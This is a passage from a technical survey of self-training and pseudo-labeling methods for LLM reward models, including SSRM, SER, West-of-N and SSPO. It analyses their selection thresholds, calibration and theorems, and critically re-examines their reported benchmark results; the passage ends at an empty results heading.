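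A reward model that always picks the longer response is also 80% accurate in a pool where the longer response is better 80% of the time. Its errors are the pairs in which the shorter response is better. Paraphrasing a response leaves its length about the same, so the paraphrases of a mislabeled pair are mislabeled too. The neighborhood of the errors therefore contains only errors, which means the theorem's c is 1 and its guarantee does not apply. Retraining leaves the error rate at 20%, and the new model may be more confident in its mistakes because hard labels widen the score gaps.

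A different kind of small change might help. Trimming the padding from the longer response until it is the shorter of the two would make the pair a neighbor of pairs that the model labels differently. This works only if trimming doesn't change which response is better, which is the separation assumption again.

Something similar may have happened to Gemma-2B in SSRM. On difficult chat comparisons, which tend to favor simpler answers, the model scored 36% both after training on the seed set and after three rounds of self-training. However, it reached only 37.5% even when trained on every human label.

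No one appears to have measured expansion for preference pairs. Wei and colleagues looked for evidence of it in artificially generated images. Lang and colleagues used paraphrases to estimate a related quantity for their movie reviews, with an approximate search because an exact check over all possible groups is computationally intractable. They obtained 0.85 for negative reviews, where the classifier corrected the rule, and 0.50 for positive reviews, where it did not. Their scale differs from that of Wei and colleagues, so these values can't be compared with the threshold of 3. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from one dataset and one rule.

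SSRM also lacks the penalty for inconsistency that the theorem requires. A language model may treat paraphrases alike without such a penalty, and Lang and colleagues prove similar bounds for models that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors. But both theories assume that every input has one true label. For preference pairs on which people disagree, it isn't clear what a corrected label would be.

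### A theorem that promises too much

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* offers a much simpler guarantee for a reward model that labels single answers good or bad. Its theorem assumes that the initial model is right more than half the time, and that in every round the model's confident labels are also right more than half the time. The theorem concludes that with an "appropriate" threshold, which it does not define, accuracy never falls from one round to the next and so converges.

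The proof is by induction, and the step from one round to the next has a gap. That step relies on the claim that accuracy can't fall, because most of the selected labels are correct and retraining on them reinforces correct predictions. But labels that are right more than half the time may still be less accurate than the model's current predictions. A model that is 70% accurate and retrains on labels that are 60% correct meets both assumptions, and if it learns to match those labels, its accuracy can drop toward 60%.

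Accuracy can drop further than that. Suppose a model labels 1,000 answers, half of them very long or very short. It confidently labels the long ones good and the short ones bad, and is right 60% of the time. It scores the other 500, which are of medium length, by their content, with less confidence, and is right 80% of the time. Overall it gets 300 + 400 = 700 answers right. Only the confident half enters the training set, where the rule "longer is better" matches every label. A new model that learns this rule is still right on 300 of the very long or very short answers, but on only 250 of the medium-length ones if length is unrelated to quality among them. Its accuracy is 55%, compared with the original model's 70%.

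Requiring the confident labels to be more accurate than the model as a whole would not close the gap. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the extreme answers and 70% of the middling ones, or 80% overall. Retraining on the confident half could produce the same rule, which would be right on 90% of the extreme answers but only 50% of the middling ones, or 70% overall. The result depends on how well a model trained on the selected labels does on the answers left out, and neither assumption covers this. Keeping the seed set in every round, as SSRM does, offers some protection because the set includes human labels for answers of all lengths.

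Even if the proof were sound, the theorem would guarantee only that accuracy does not fall, which is also true of a model that never changes. Guarantees against harm exist for simpler models, but they need more assumptions. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, describes one for linear classifiers, which requires a suitable starting point and enough unlabeled examples. The main text of *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* is more cautious than its appendix. It says the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis and reports a case where the second round made a reward model less accurate.

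## Choosing which self-made labels to keep

A confidence threshold controls how many pseudo-labels enter the training set and how many of them are correct. Raising the threshold removes errors, but also correct labels and most of the close comparisons.

### Quantity against correctness

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 pairs, a reward model with a confidence threshold of 0.8 keeps 40,000 pseudo-labels, of which 3,200 (8%) are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 increases the number kept to 75,000, of which 12,000 (16%) are wrong.

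The extra labels are less accurate than these averages. Lowering the threshold adds 35,000 labels, of which 8,800 are wrong, so only about 75% of the additions are correct. But it also raises the number of correct labels from 36,800 to 63,000.

If the errors are random, 75,000 labels with 16% errors are probably better than 40,000 with 8% errors. In the simple case Das and colleagues analyzed, the number of examples a classifier needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the share of wrong labels. By that measure, the larger set is equivalent to about 35,000 perfect labels and the smaller set to about 28,000.

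But if many of the 12,000 wrong labels share a cause, such as a preference for long responses, adding more labels of the same kind won't average out the error. A strict threshold, however, keeps the pairs that were easiest for the labeling model, so the new model trains on few close ones. The best threshold therefore depends on the model and the pool, and a developer has to measure both.

### Measuring calibration

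The measurement requires human labels for a random sample of the pool, and the reward model must never train on that sample. The developer groups these pairs by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels. For 1,000 pairs from the invented pool, the result might look like this.

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
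| 0.5 to 0.6 | 250 | 55% | 56% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 350 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 90% | 92% |

This model is underconfident, mostly in the middle group. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. Here it is (250 × 1 + 350 × 5 + 400 × 2) / 1,000, or 2.8 percentage points.

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence with a single number T, the temperature:

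corrected confidence = σ(|r₁ − r₂| / T).

For a preference model that answers A or B, the logarithm of the ratio between the two letters' probabilities replaces the score gap. The developer chooses the T with the lowest loss on the held-out pairs. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. For example, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75. The underconfident model in the table needs a T below 1. T = 0.85 raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.73 and 0.90 to 0.93, both closer to the measured accuracy.

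Temperature scaling never changes which response wins or how the pairs rank by confidence, so a developer who keeps the most confident 40% of the pool will keep the same pairs with or without it. It matters when the method depends on the confidence values themselves, for instance when a fixed threshold of 0.8 applies in every round or when training uses the probabilities as soft labels.

### Setting the threshold from measured accuracy

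The developer can use the same held-out pairs to set the threshold. The developer decides what error rate is acceptable, then finds the lowest threshold at which the held-out pairs above it stay within that rate. If the limit is 10%, a threshold of 0.8 passes in the invented pool and 0.6 fails, so the lowest acceptable threshold lies between them. Retraining changes the model's confidence, so the developer should repeat the measurement in each round.

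The estimate is less precise when the sample is small. The 92% figure comes from 400 held-out pairs that cleared the threshold, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 2.7 points. The 40,000 selected labels could therefore contain about 2,100 to 4,300 errors. With only 100 held-out pairs in total, about 40 would clear the threshold, and the margin would be more than eight points.

Errors in the human labels also distort the measurement. If a quarter of them were wrong, as the level of agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data suggests, a reward model that was always right would appear to be 75% accurate. Using the majority label from three independent annotators would raise this figure to about 84%, at three times the price. So if measured accuracy above the threshold is 80%, the pseudo-labels may be good and the human labels noisy.

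### Calibration in SSRM

He and colleagues reported SSRM results only for a threshold of 0.8. They also plotted calibration curves for Gemma-2B, which was underconfident after training on the seed set, especially for predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds, its curve was closer to perfect calibration and had improved notably at high confidence.

When a model is underconfident, a confidence threshold of 0.8 is stricter than it appears, because more than 80% of the labels near it are correct. This would have helped Gemma-2B in the first round, when errors most affect later rounds.

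The improvement in calibration is somewhat surprising, since hard labels make a model more certain whether or not the labels are correct. The model may have started out underconfident, in which case greater certainty would have improved its calibration. The same training might make a well-calibrated model overconfident. He and colleagues did not plot curves for their other two models and gave no calibration error for Gemma-2B, so it is hard to tell how general or how large the improvement was.

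Gemma-2B at first gave most correct labels a probability near 0.5, and after three rounds these probabilities had shifted upward. Together with the curves, this suggests that the model's added confidence was largely justified, but it doesn't show that 0.8 was a better choice than 0.7 or 0.9.

### The two filters in SER

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* presents SER, a method that changes its selection rule as training proceeds. SER applies the logistic function to the reward model's score for each response, and the researchers treat the result as the probability that the response is good.

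SER has two filters. The good–bad filter keeps a pair if one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. The gap filter keeps a pair if the two scores differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad. The good–bad filter is meant for clear cases and the gap filter for finer distinctions.

Each round runs as follows.

1. The current reward model scores both responses in every unlabeled pair.
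2. If enough pairs pass the good–bad filter, the round uses those pairs. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, "enough" meant about 600.
3. If too few pass, the round uses the gap filter, provided that enough pairs pass that one.
4. If too few pairs pass either filter, training stops.
5. Otherwise, the researchers add the selected pairs to those from earlier rounds and retrain the reward model.

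The retraining loss is max(0, Δ − (winner's score − loser's score)), which is zero once the winner leads by a margin of at least Δ. SER keeps the pairs from earlier rounds, so a wrong pseudo-label can stay in the training set after the model's confidence in it has fallen, whereas SSRM would drop that label.

This order of checks makes sense only if SER removes the pairs it selects from the pool. Otherwise, as the model got better at separating responses each round, more pairs would pass the good–bad filter and SER would never reach the gap filter. The description of the stopping rule implies that selected pairs are removed, but the algorithm does not include that step.

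### How strict the filters are

Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 barely distinguish the two responses. Converting them back to a score gap and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives a confidence of only about 0.60 that the first response is better. SSRM required 0.8, and SURF required 0.99 or more. The conversion is rough because SER does not train with the Bradley–Terry loss, but the good–bad filter clearly admits some very uncertain pairs.

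The gap filter is stricter in this respect, although the researchers describe it as the filter for harder cases. A difference of 0.3 corresponds to a confidence of at least 0.78. Four invented pairs show how the filters treat different scores.

| Scores | Difference | Good–bad filter | Gap filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.12 | Kept | Rejected |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.60 | Kept | Kept |
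| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.35 | Rejected | Kept |
| 0.54 and 0.30 | 0.24 | Rejected | Rejected |

The scores in the last row differ by twice as much as those in the first, yet neither filter keeps the last pair. The good–bad filter rejects it because 0.54 falls just short of "good." But that boundary means little, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 0.5 need not separate good responses from bad ones.

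The researchers tried three values for each threshold: 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 for a good response, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 for a bad one, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the difference. They chose the loosest value for each, saying that these gave the most consistent improvements. Since the best values were at the edge of the range, even looser ones might have done better. Knowing how accurate the pseudo-labels were at each setting could also explain why such weak confidence was enough.

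The SER paper doesn't say which data its authors used to tune the thresholds. It describes training and test sets but no separate validation set, and it calls the data behind its round-by-round accuracy figures "validation" in one place and "test" in another. If the authors tuned the thresholds on the test pairs, the final accuracies are somewhat too high, probably by no more than a point or two. That is small compared with most of SER's gains over the seed set but as large as most of the differences between SER and full labeling. Tuning on any labeled data also uses human labels beyond the seed set.

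### SER's results

The researchers trained the first reward model on 15% of the labeled pairs and treated the rest as unlabeled. They compared SER with a model trained on all the labels. Humans labeled HH-RLHF and Summarize, a collection of summary comparisons. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, and the StackOverflow labels come from users' votes on answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which the reward model scored the preferred response higher.

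| Dataset | Model | Seed set only | SER | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Llama3-8B | 56.9 | 68.56 | 70.45 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 56.01 | 68.1 | 67.97 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama2-13B | 59.47 | 70.26 | 71.11 |
| Summarize | Llama3-8B | 58.01 | 68.42 | 68.61 |
| Summarize | Mistral-7B | 55.84 | 65.49 | 63.56 |
| Summarize | Llama2-13B | 63.2 | 69.19 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama3-8B | 62.54 | 74.46 | 73.92 |
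| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 61.4 | 70 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama2-13B | 66.5 | 72.69 | 74.53 |
| StackOverflow | Llama3-8B | 69 | 70.8 | 69 |
| StackOverflow | Mistral-7B | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| StackOverflow | Llama2-13B | 65.1 | 69.2 | 68.7 |

SER improved accuracy in all twelve cases, by 7.9 points on average. It finished an average of 0.3 points below full labeling, but above it in five cases. Pseudo-labels are unlikely to be better than the true ones, and differences of one or two points could come from chance or from SER's extra rounds of training. The researchers report no repeated runs that would settle this.

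The gains were smallest on StackOverflow, where Llama3-8B scored 69% with either 15% or all of the real labels, so pseudo-labels had little room to improve the score.

The table mostly contradicts the researchers' suggestion that larger models benefit more from SER. Llama2-13B, the largest of the three models, gained the least on every dataset except StackOverflow. It also started with the highest accuracy on those datasets, so it had less room to improve.

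The paper also uses RewardBench to test the reward models trained on UltraFeedback. For Llama3-8B, it reports average scores of 59.1 for the seed set, 72.3 for SER and 75.9 for all labels. However, the plain averages of the four category scores it lists are 59.2, 74.6 and 73.3, which would put SER ahead of full labeling. SER improved considerably on the seed set under both sets of averages, but it is unclear whether it beat full labeling.

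### The weak second round

The first round of SER added 4.5 points on average. The second round used the good–bad filter again and helped the least of the three, and it made Llama2-13B less accurate on UltraFeedback. The researchers conclude that the models could learn little from more clear-cut pairs. In the third round they switched to the gap filter, and accuracy rose again.

This explanation is plausible and matches the concern that strict selection gives a model too few close comparisons. But there is no reported third round with the good–bad filter, so one can't tell how much the switch contributed to the later improvement. The gap filter also requires a larger minimum difference in scores, so the improvement may have come from cleaner labels rather than harder pairs.

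### Reinforcement learning with SER

The researchers then used SER reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On HH-RLHF prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained models to the same models before PPO. On MT-Bench, Llama3-8B trained with SER won 116 comparisons against its pre-PPO version, tied 112 and lost 92. Against a model trained with a reward model that used fully labeled data, it won 96, tied 110 and lost 114. Mistral-7B trained with SER won 73, tied 199 and lost 48 against its pre-PPO version, and won 61, tied 214 and lost 45 against the model trained using fully labeled data.

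These results suggest that an SER reward model is good enough for reinforcement learning and roughly comparable to a fully labeled one. They don't show that self-training helped, because the researchers did not run PPO with the seed-only reward model. That model might also have improved the language model, perhaps by nearly as much.

### Pairing the best and worst responses

A developer can also create pairs that are easier to label correctly, instead of choosing among existing ones. For *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the language model, used their reward model to find the best and the worst, and paired these two with the best as the winner. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N."

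Two random responses are often close in quality, so the reward model may easily rank them wrongly. The highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses usually differ much more. Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the labels and found that they became more accurate as the number of responses grew.

They also prove a guarantee that applies if, for every possible pair, the reward model's probability is within ε of the true probability that people prefer the first response. As the number of sampled responses grows without limit, the chance that the selected pair has the correct label reaches at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε = 0.1. The proof compares the selected pair with one on which people's preference is nearly certain. The model gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the selected pair at least as much. The true probability for the selected pair can be lower than the model's by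 up to ε.

Both assumptions are strong. Some prompts may have no pair of responses on which people nearly always agree. And a reward model with a small average error can still have a large error on a few strange responses, which a search for the highest score tends to find. Pace and colleagues discuss this risk and saw no sign of it with up to 64 responses.

The experiment tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with an 11-billion-parameter model. The first reward model used half of the human labels, and the retrained models used equal amounts of human and self-labeled data. Each reward model ranked 64 responses, and the right-hand column shows how often a separate preference model preferred the top-ranked one to an ordinary response.

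| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of best response |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses per prompt | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best and worst responses | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Self-training on random pairs, with no confidence filter, slightly lowered accuracy, which supports He and colleagues' advice not to train on every pseudo-label. Pairing the best and worst responses raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but the retrained model only matched the model that labeled its data, which was already 72.5% accurate. The labeling model compared two responses directly, whereas the retrained model scored each response separately.

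Filtering the best–worst pairs by confidence raised accuracy further. Pace and colleagues ranked the pairs by confidence, kept only the top share, and chose the size of that share by performance on validation data. They contrast this with earlier research on summarization, in which filtering human-labeled pairs by confidence made a reward model worse. A pseudo-label for a close pair is little more than a guess, whereas a human label adds information about what people prefer.

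Repeating West-of-N with responses from a newly trained language model reduced the accuracy gains on held-out human labels but improved the responses that the reward model ranked best. Pace and colleagues explain that the human-labeled pairs contain other models' responses, so accuracy on them is an imperfect guide to how well the reward model performs on the current model's responses. Their explanation is reasonable, but the improvement was judged by models rather than people.

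The main drawback is having to generate 64 responses per prompt instead of two. A reward model that scores responses separately must score all 64. One that compares pairs would need 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair, but an elimination tournament needs only 94: 32 in the opening round, 31 among the winners to find the best response, and 31 among the losers to find the worst. The benefit also depends on the first reward model, which does the labeling. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where that model was only 66.9% accurate.

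### Agreement between models or inputs

Another way to select labels is to train several reward models and keep a pair only if they all pick the same response. Suppose three models are each right 84% of the time and make errors independently. They would all agree on about 60% of the pool, and 99% of those labels would be correct.

Reward models that share a seed set and a language model will share many errors, which this rule can't detect. Training them on different parts of the seed set or starting from different language models should make their errors less alike, but splitting a small seed set weakens each model. Using three models also triples the compute needed for training and labeling. Neither SSRM nor SER tests this rule, so the argument for it is mainly arithmetic.

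A check that takes less compute is to see whether one model gives the same answer to different versions of a pair. For a preference model that answers A or B, the simplest way is to swap the order of the responses. Keeping only pairs with the same winner in both orders removes labels that depend on position, and it requires one extra labeling pass. Swapping doesn't help with a model that scores responses separately, since order cannot affect those scores.

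Paraphrasing the responses tests for more than position bias, but a language model has to write the paraphrases, and a poor paraphrase can change which response is better. This check would also miss a preference for long responses. Li, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *SemiReward*, note a similar limitation in methods that enforce agreement between altered inputs, which need different alterations for each kind of data.

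### A learned scorer of labels

Li and colleagues train a small second network to judge the pseudo-labels. It takes an example and its proposed label and predicts a quality score between 0 and 1. The main model trains only on labels that score above a threshold. They call this network a "rewarder," but it predicts whether a label is correct rather than whether people would like a response.

The target for the quality score is

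quality = ½ × (cosine similarity of proposed and true labels) + ½.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When each label is a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, a correct label has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0.5.

Training has two stages. In the first, a generator network proposes labels for examples whose true labels are known. Its proposals are nearly random at first and gradually improve. The scorer learns to tell good proposals from bad ones, without affecting the main model. In the second stage, the scorer selects pseudo-labels while continuing to train on a random tenth of a pool that combines the labeled data with the selected pseudo-labels. Because it treats those pseudo-labels as true, it can reinforce its own mistakes. Li and colleagues rely on the random sampling to limit this.

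SemiReward was tested on 13 standard datasets of images, text and audio. On three of these, one of each kind, the final pseudo-labels were 3.1 to 3.5% more accurate than those from FlexMatch, an existing method that selects labels by confidence. SemiReward required little extra computation because its two added networks are small and use features that the main model has already computed.

The tests did not include language reward models, where the approach may help less. When there are only two possible labels, judging whether "first response better" is correct is the same task as deciding which response is better. The scorer would in effect be a second reward model trained on the same seed set with the same features. Like any second model, it might catch some errors, but there is no clear reason to expect the gains that Li and colleagues found on tasks with many classes.

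### Softening doubtful labels

A developer can also keep doubtful pairs but train on them less strongly. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this while training a language model with DPO. The language model itself can rank responses, using an implied score based on how much more likely each response is now than before preference training. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into a confidence that one is better than the other.

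In each round, the language model wrote two responses to each new prompt and labeled the pair itself. For the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence, Kim and colleagues replaced the hard label with a smoothed one:

loss = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the labeled winner is better. This sets the target to 0.9 instead of 1. At p = 0.55, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap changes from −0.45 to −0.35. The pair still pushes the model toward its guess, with a little over three-quarters of the original strength. Since this affects only a tenth of the pairs, one would expect a small effect.

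One way to choose the pairs with doubtful labels is to exaggerate the changes that training has made to the model so far, which imitates a model trained for longer. This adds almost no computation, because direct preference optimization (DPO) already needs the predictions of both the current model and the earlier one.

The experiments started with 2,000 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback and used Mistral-7B. The results below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and average scores on MT-Bench.

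| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Seed set only | 9.03% | 6.81 |
| Self-labeled pairs, hard labels | 14.41% | 6.86 |
| With smoothing | 14.7% | 7.09 |
| With smoothing and exaggerated changes | 15.39% | 6.94 |

Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from the self-labeled pairs, before any smoothing. Smoothing added 0.3 points, and choosing the doubtful pairs better added another 0.7. In a separate test with three different seed sets, the full method scored 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38% after two rounds, so an improvement of one point could easily be chance. On MT-Bench, the full method did worse than smoothing alone. The evidence for smoothing is therefore weak, though adding it takes almost no extra work.

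Training on every self-labeled pair worked much better for Kim and colleagues than for Pace and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues judged the language model's responses and did not report how accurately it ranked pairs. Their model's responses also grew longer, from an average of about 1,800 characters after training on the seed set to about 2,750 after two rounds of self-labeling.

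## Labeling single responses that have no rival

Much of the text available for training has only one response per prompt, including most collections of example answers used to teach language models to follow instructions. A reward model can score these responses, but a developer then has to decide which scores count as good. The same problem arose with the 0.5 boundary in SER's good–bad filter.

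### Why scores from different prompts do not compare

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and training on pairs never determines it.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a reward model gives scores of 101 and 100 to the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt, and 1 and 0 to those for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 labels both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. No threshold labels more than three of the four correctly. Subtracting each pair's average (100.5 and 0.5) gives 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, and a threshold of zero then labels all four correctly.

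A response without a rival has no pair average to subtract, so the reward model must learn to keep its scores centered on zero. If annotators compared two excellent answers to one prompt and two poor answers to another, centering scores the weaker of the excellent answers below the stronger of the poor ones. A "good" label therefore means only that a response would probably beat a typical rival.

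In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they combined several reward models. Taking the median or lowest of the models' scores makes no sense if each model adds its own constant. They note that reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem.

A developer can also generate a second response to each prompt and label the pair, as Lee and colleagues did to test SSRM. This takes extra computing time. The two responses may also come from visibly different writers, and a reward model could learn to recognize the writer instead of the better answer.

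### How SSPO sets a threshold

Lee and colleagues use single responses directly in their own method, Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO). SSPO has no separate reward model. It trains the language model that writes the answers and derives an implied reward from that model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = (β / length of y) × log P(y | x), with β = 10.

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. A response scores highly when the language model gives its words a high average probability.

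Each training batch contains labeled pairs and single responses. SSPO scores the labeled responses and estimates how the scores of preferred and rejected responses are distributed, by placing a small bell curve on each score and averaging the curves. It then finds the threshold δ with the lowest estimated error,

error(δ) = ½ × share of preferred responses below δ + ½ × share of rejected responses above δ.

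If 20% of preferred responses fall below the threshold and 30% of rejected ones fall above it, the error is 25%, the average of the two rates. The equal weights reflect an assumption that half of the single responses are good. Because one batch contains few labeled scores, SSPO moves its working threshold only 5% of the way toward each new estimate.

SSPO labels each unpaired response "good" if its reward r is above a threshold δ and "bad" if it is below. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one. Unlike SSRM, SSPO keeps doubtful cases, those near the threshold, and they have the largest effect on training. The slope of the loss with respect to r is 0.5 in magnitude at the threshold but only 0.05 three units away. Lee and colleagues write that the loss pushes strongly on responses far from the threshold, but this contradicts their formula.

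To limit early mistakes, SSPO shifts weight gradually from the human labels to the pseudo-labels:

total loss = γ × loss on labeled pairs + (1 − γ) × loss on single responses.

The weight γ starts at 1 and decays exponentially, but never below the labeled share of the data. With 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 single responses, that minimum is 2.9%.

The implied reward can't shift as freely as a separate reward model's scores, since the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1. But it still differs between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. The words of a correct arithmetic solution are easier to predict than the words of a good poem, so a shared threshold may label too many solutions good and too many poems bad. The single responses have no preference labels to check this against.

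Methods that learn from people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks need a similar reference point. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), KTO uses the average implied reward of other responses in the batch, or zero if that average is negative. Binary Classifier Optimization instead averages over contrasting pairs, which reduces bias. The paper that introduced it, *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), also requires the approved and rejected responses to have similar prompts. Otherwise, a model might learn, for example, that answers about code are bad because most thumbs-down marks came from coding questions.

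### Testing the threshold theorem

Lee and colleagues support their threshold with a theorem. It states that, with probability at least 1 − α, some threshold lies above the score of every rejected response in the labeled set and below the score of every preferred one. It assumes that the scores are independent draws from two distributions with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If both have standard deviation s and the threshold lies a distance t from each mean, the theorem also requires

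2n × exp(−t² / 2s²) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labeled pairs.

For 611 pairs and α = 0.05, t must be at least 4.5 standard deviations, so the two means must be at least nine standard deviations apart. A model whose scores were that well separated would already rank nearly every pair correctly and have little left to learn. The required distance grows with the number of labels, reaching about ten standard deviations for 6,113 pairs.

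With a realistic reward model, labeling single responses is less accurate than ranking pairs, even at the best threshold. Suppose the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and its scores are normally distributed and independent within each pair. The mean scores of the better and worse responses are then only about one standard deviation apart, and the best threshold mislabels 32% of single responses.

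The theorem also covers only the labeled responses, but the threshold has to divide the unlabeled pool. Lee and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual foundation, and SSPO's procedure does not depend on it. They report that the two score distributions overlap considerably early in training and separate later. But training directly widens the score gaps between labeled responses, so their separation does not show that the pool is equally easy to divide.

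### Does 1% of the labels beat 10%?

The best-known claim about SSPO is that Mistral-7B trained on 1% of UltraFeedback (611 labeled pairs) surpasses strong baselines trained on 10% (6,113 pairs). GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback labels, so the experiment shows a reduction in AI labels rather than human labels. The single responses came from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations.

DPO and SimPO normally train only on the labeled pairs. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues extended both methods by also training the model to imitate the UltraChat responses, treating every response as good. The table gives Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. The third row shows Kim and colleagues' self-labeling method, described in the previous section.

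| Training | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| DPO plus imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SimPO plus imitation | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

The claim holds on this measure, since SSPO scored 26.7% with 611 pairs and the best main baseline scored 19.1% with 6,113. But with the same 611 pairs, adding imitation to DPO raised its score by 9.5 points, to within 0.2 points of SSPO's, a difference that could easily be chance. SSPO led SimPO plus imitation by more, 1.6 points with the smaller set and 2.7 with the larger. That comparison is perhaps fairer, because SSPO uses SimPO's implied reward. In both comparisons, most of the improvement came from the additional text and not from labeling it good or bad.

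In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with KTO answered a question about how to sew on a button with two vague sentences, while the SSPO model gave numbered steps, as did the closest UltraChat answer. Lee and colleagues see the numbered format as a latent preference that SSPO extracted from the text, but a model could learn the format by imitation alone.

The claim is weaker on other measures and models. Without the length correction, SSPO with 611 pairs won 18.1% of comparisons, slightly less than the 18.7% for Spread Preference Annotation with 6,113. For Llama3-8B, SSPO's length-corrected win rate was 14.8% with 611 pairs, while KTO's was 16.7% with 6,113. The schedule contributed little, since fixing γ at 0.5 lowered Mistral-7B's win rate by 0.7 points with either number of pairs.

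A small artificial experiment gives better evidence that the pseudo-labels themselves can help. GPT-2-small was trained to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest, using labeled pairs and 1,000 single examples. With 100 pairs, SSPO reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for DPO. With 1,000 pairs, DPO matched SSPO.

Lee and colleagues also swapped some of the labels to test robustness. With half swapped, SSPO still scored 75.7% after training on ten pairs, but the score fell to 56.3% with 100 pairs. The half-swapped labels no longer favored short words over long ones, so SSPO can't have reached 75.7% by learning from them. Chance or the choice of training settings is a likelier explanation.

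### How PerSPL labels responses for each user

PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, deals with the shifting scores directly. Unlike SSPO, it trains a reward model, and it can give the same response different pseudo-labels for different users. A small trainable layer on top of a fixed language model learns a few shared scoring rules. Each user has their own mix of these rules, so PerSPL can adapt to a new user by fitting only a few weights.

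To keep scores comparable across prompts, PerSPL adds a centering penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

penalty = average over labeled pairs of ((r_winner + r_loser) / 2)².

The penalty pulls each pair's average score toward zero without directly shrinking the gap between the two scores. If every pair had an average of exactly zero, a response would score above zero whenever it beat its rival, and single responses would be as easy to label as pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues had used the same penalty but squared the sum of the scores instead of their average. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, lists their version as an option, off by default, and recommends a weight of 0.01. PerSPL uses the same weight, but squaring the sum makes the library's penalty four times as strong.

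Xu and colleagues prove that the variation in pair averages limits how much accuracy can suffer across prompts. Let L_pair be the usual loss, and L_cross the loss when a preferred response from one pair is compared with a rejected response from another. Then

L_cross ≤ L_pair + ¼ × variance of the pair averages.

In the example with scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for the other, the variance is 2,500, so the bound is almost uninformative. After centering, the variance is zero, and comparisons across prompts are no harder on average than comparisons within a pair.

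Each round of PerSPL runs as follows.

1. Give the trainable layer new random values and train it. The first round uses only the labeled comparisons and the centering penalty.
2. For each user, fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Preferred responses count as 1 and rejected responses as 0, and the curve may never fall as the score rises.
3. Score responses from the shared pool. Label a response good if its probability is above a cut-off such as 0.8, bad if it is below 0.2, and leave it out otherwise.
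4. In the next round, train on the labeled comparisons and the new pseudo-labels together. The comparisons have 60% to 80% of the weight, depending on the dataset.

Suppose a user's labeled responses have scores of −0.6 (rejected), −0.1 (preferred), 0.1 (rejected) and 0.7 (preferred). With rejected as 0 and preferred as 1, the raw values are 0, 1, 0, 1. The middle two are out of order, so the fitting procedure averages them and produces 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. A pool response scoring 0.7 receives the label "good," one scoring −0.6 receives "bad," and one scoring 0 receives no label. The loss for pseudo-labels has the same form as in SSPO, and its threshold is the lowest score at which the user's curve reaches one half, here −0.1.

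PerSPL fits each curve to the same comparisons that trained the reward model. A model usually separates its training pairs better than new ones, so the curves are probably overconfident. They are also fitted to few data points, since most users in the experiments had between 9 and 50 labeled comparisons.

### PerSPL's results

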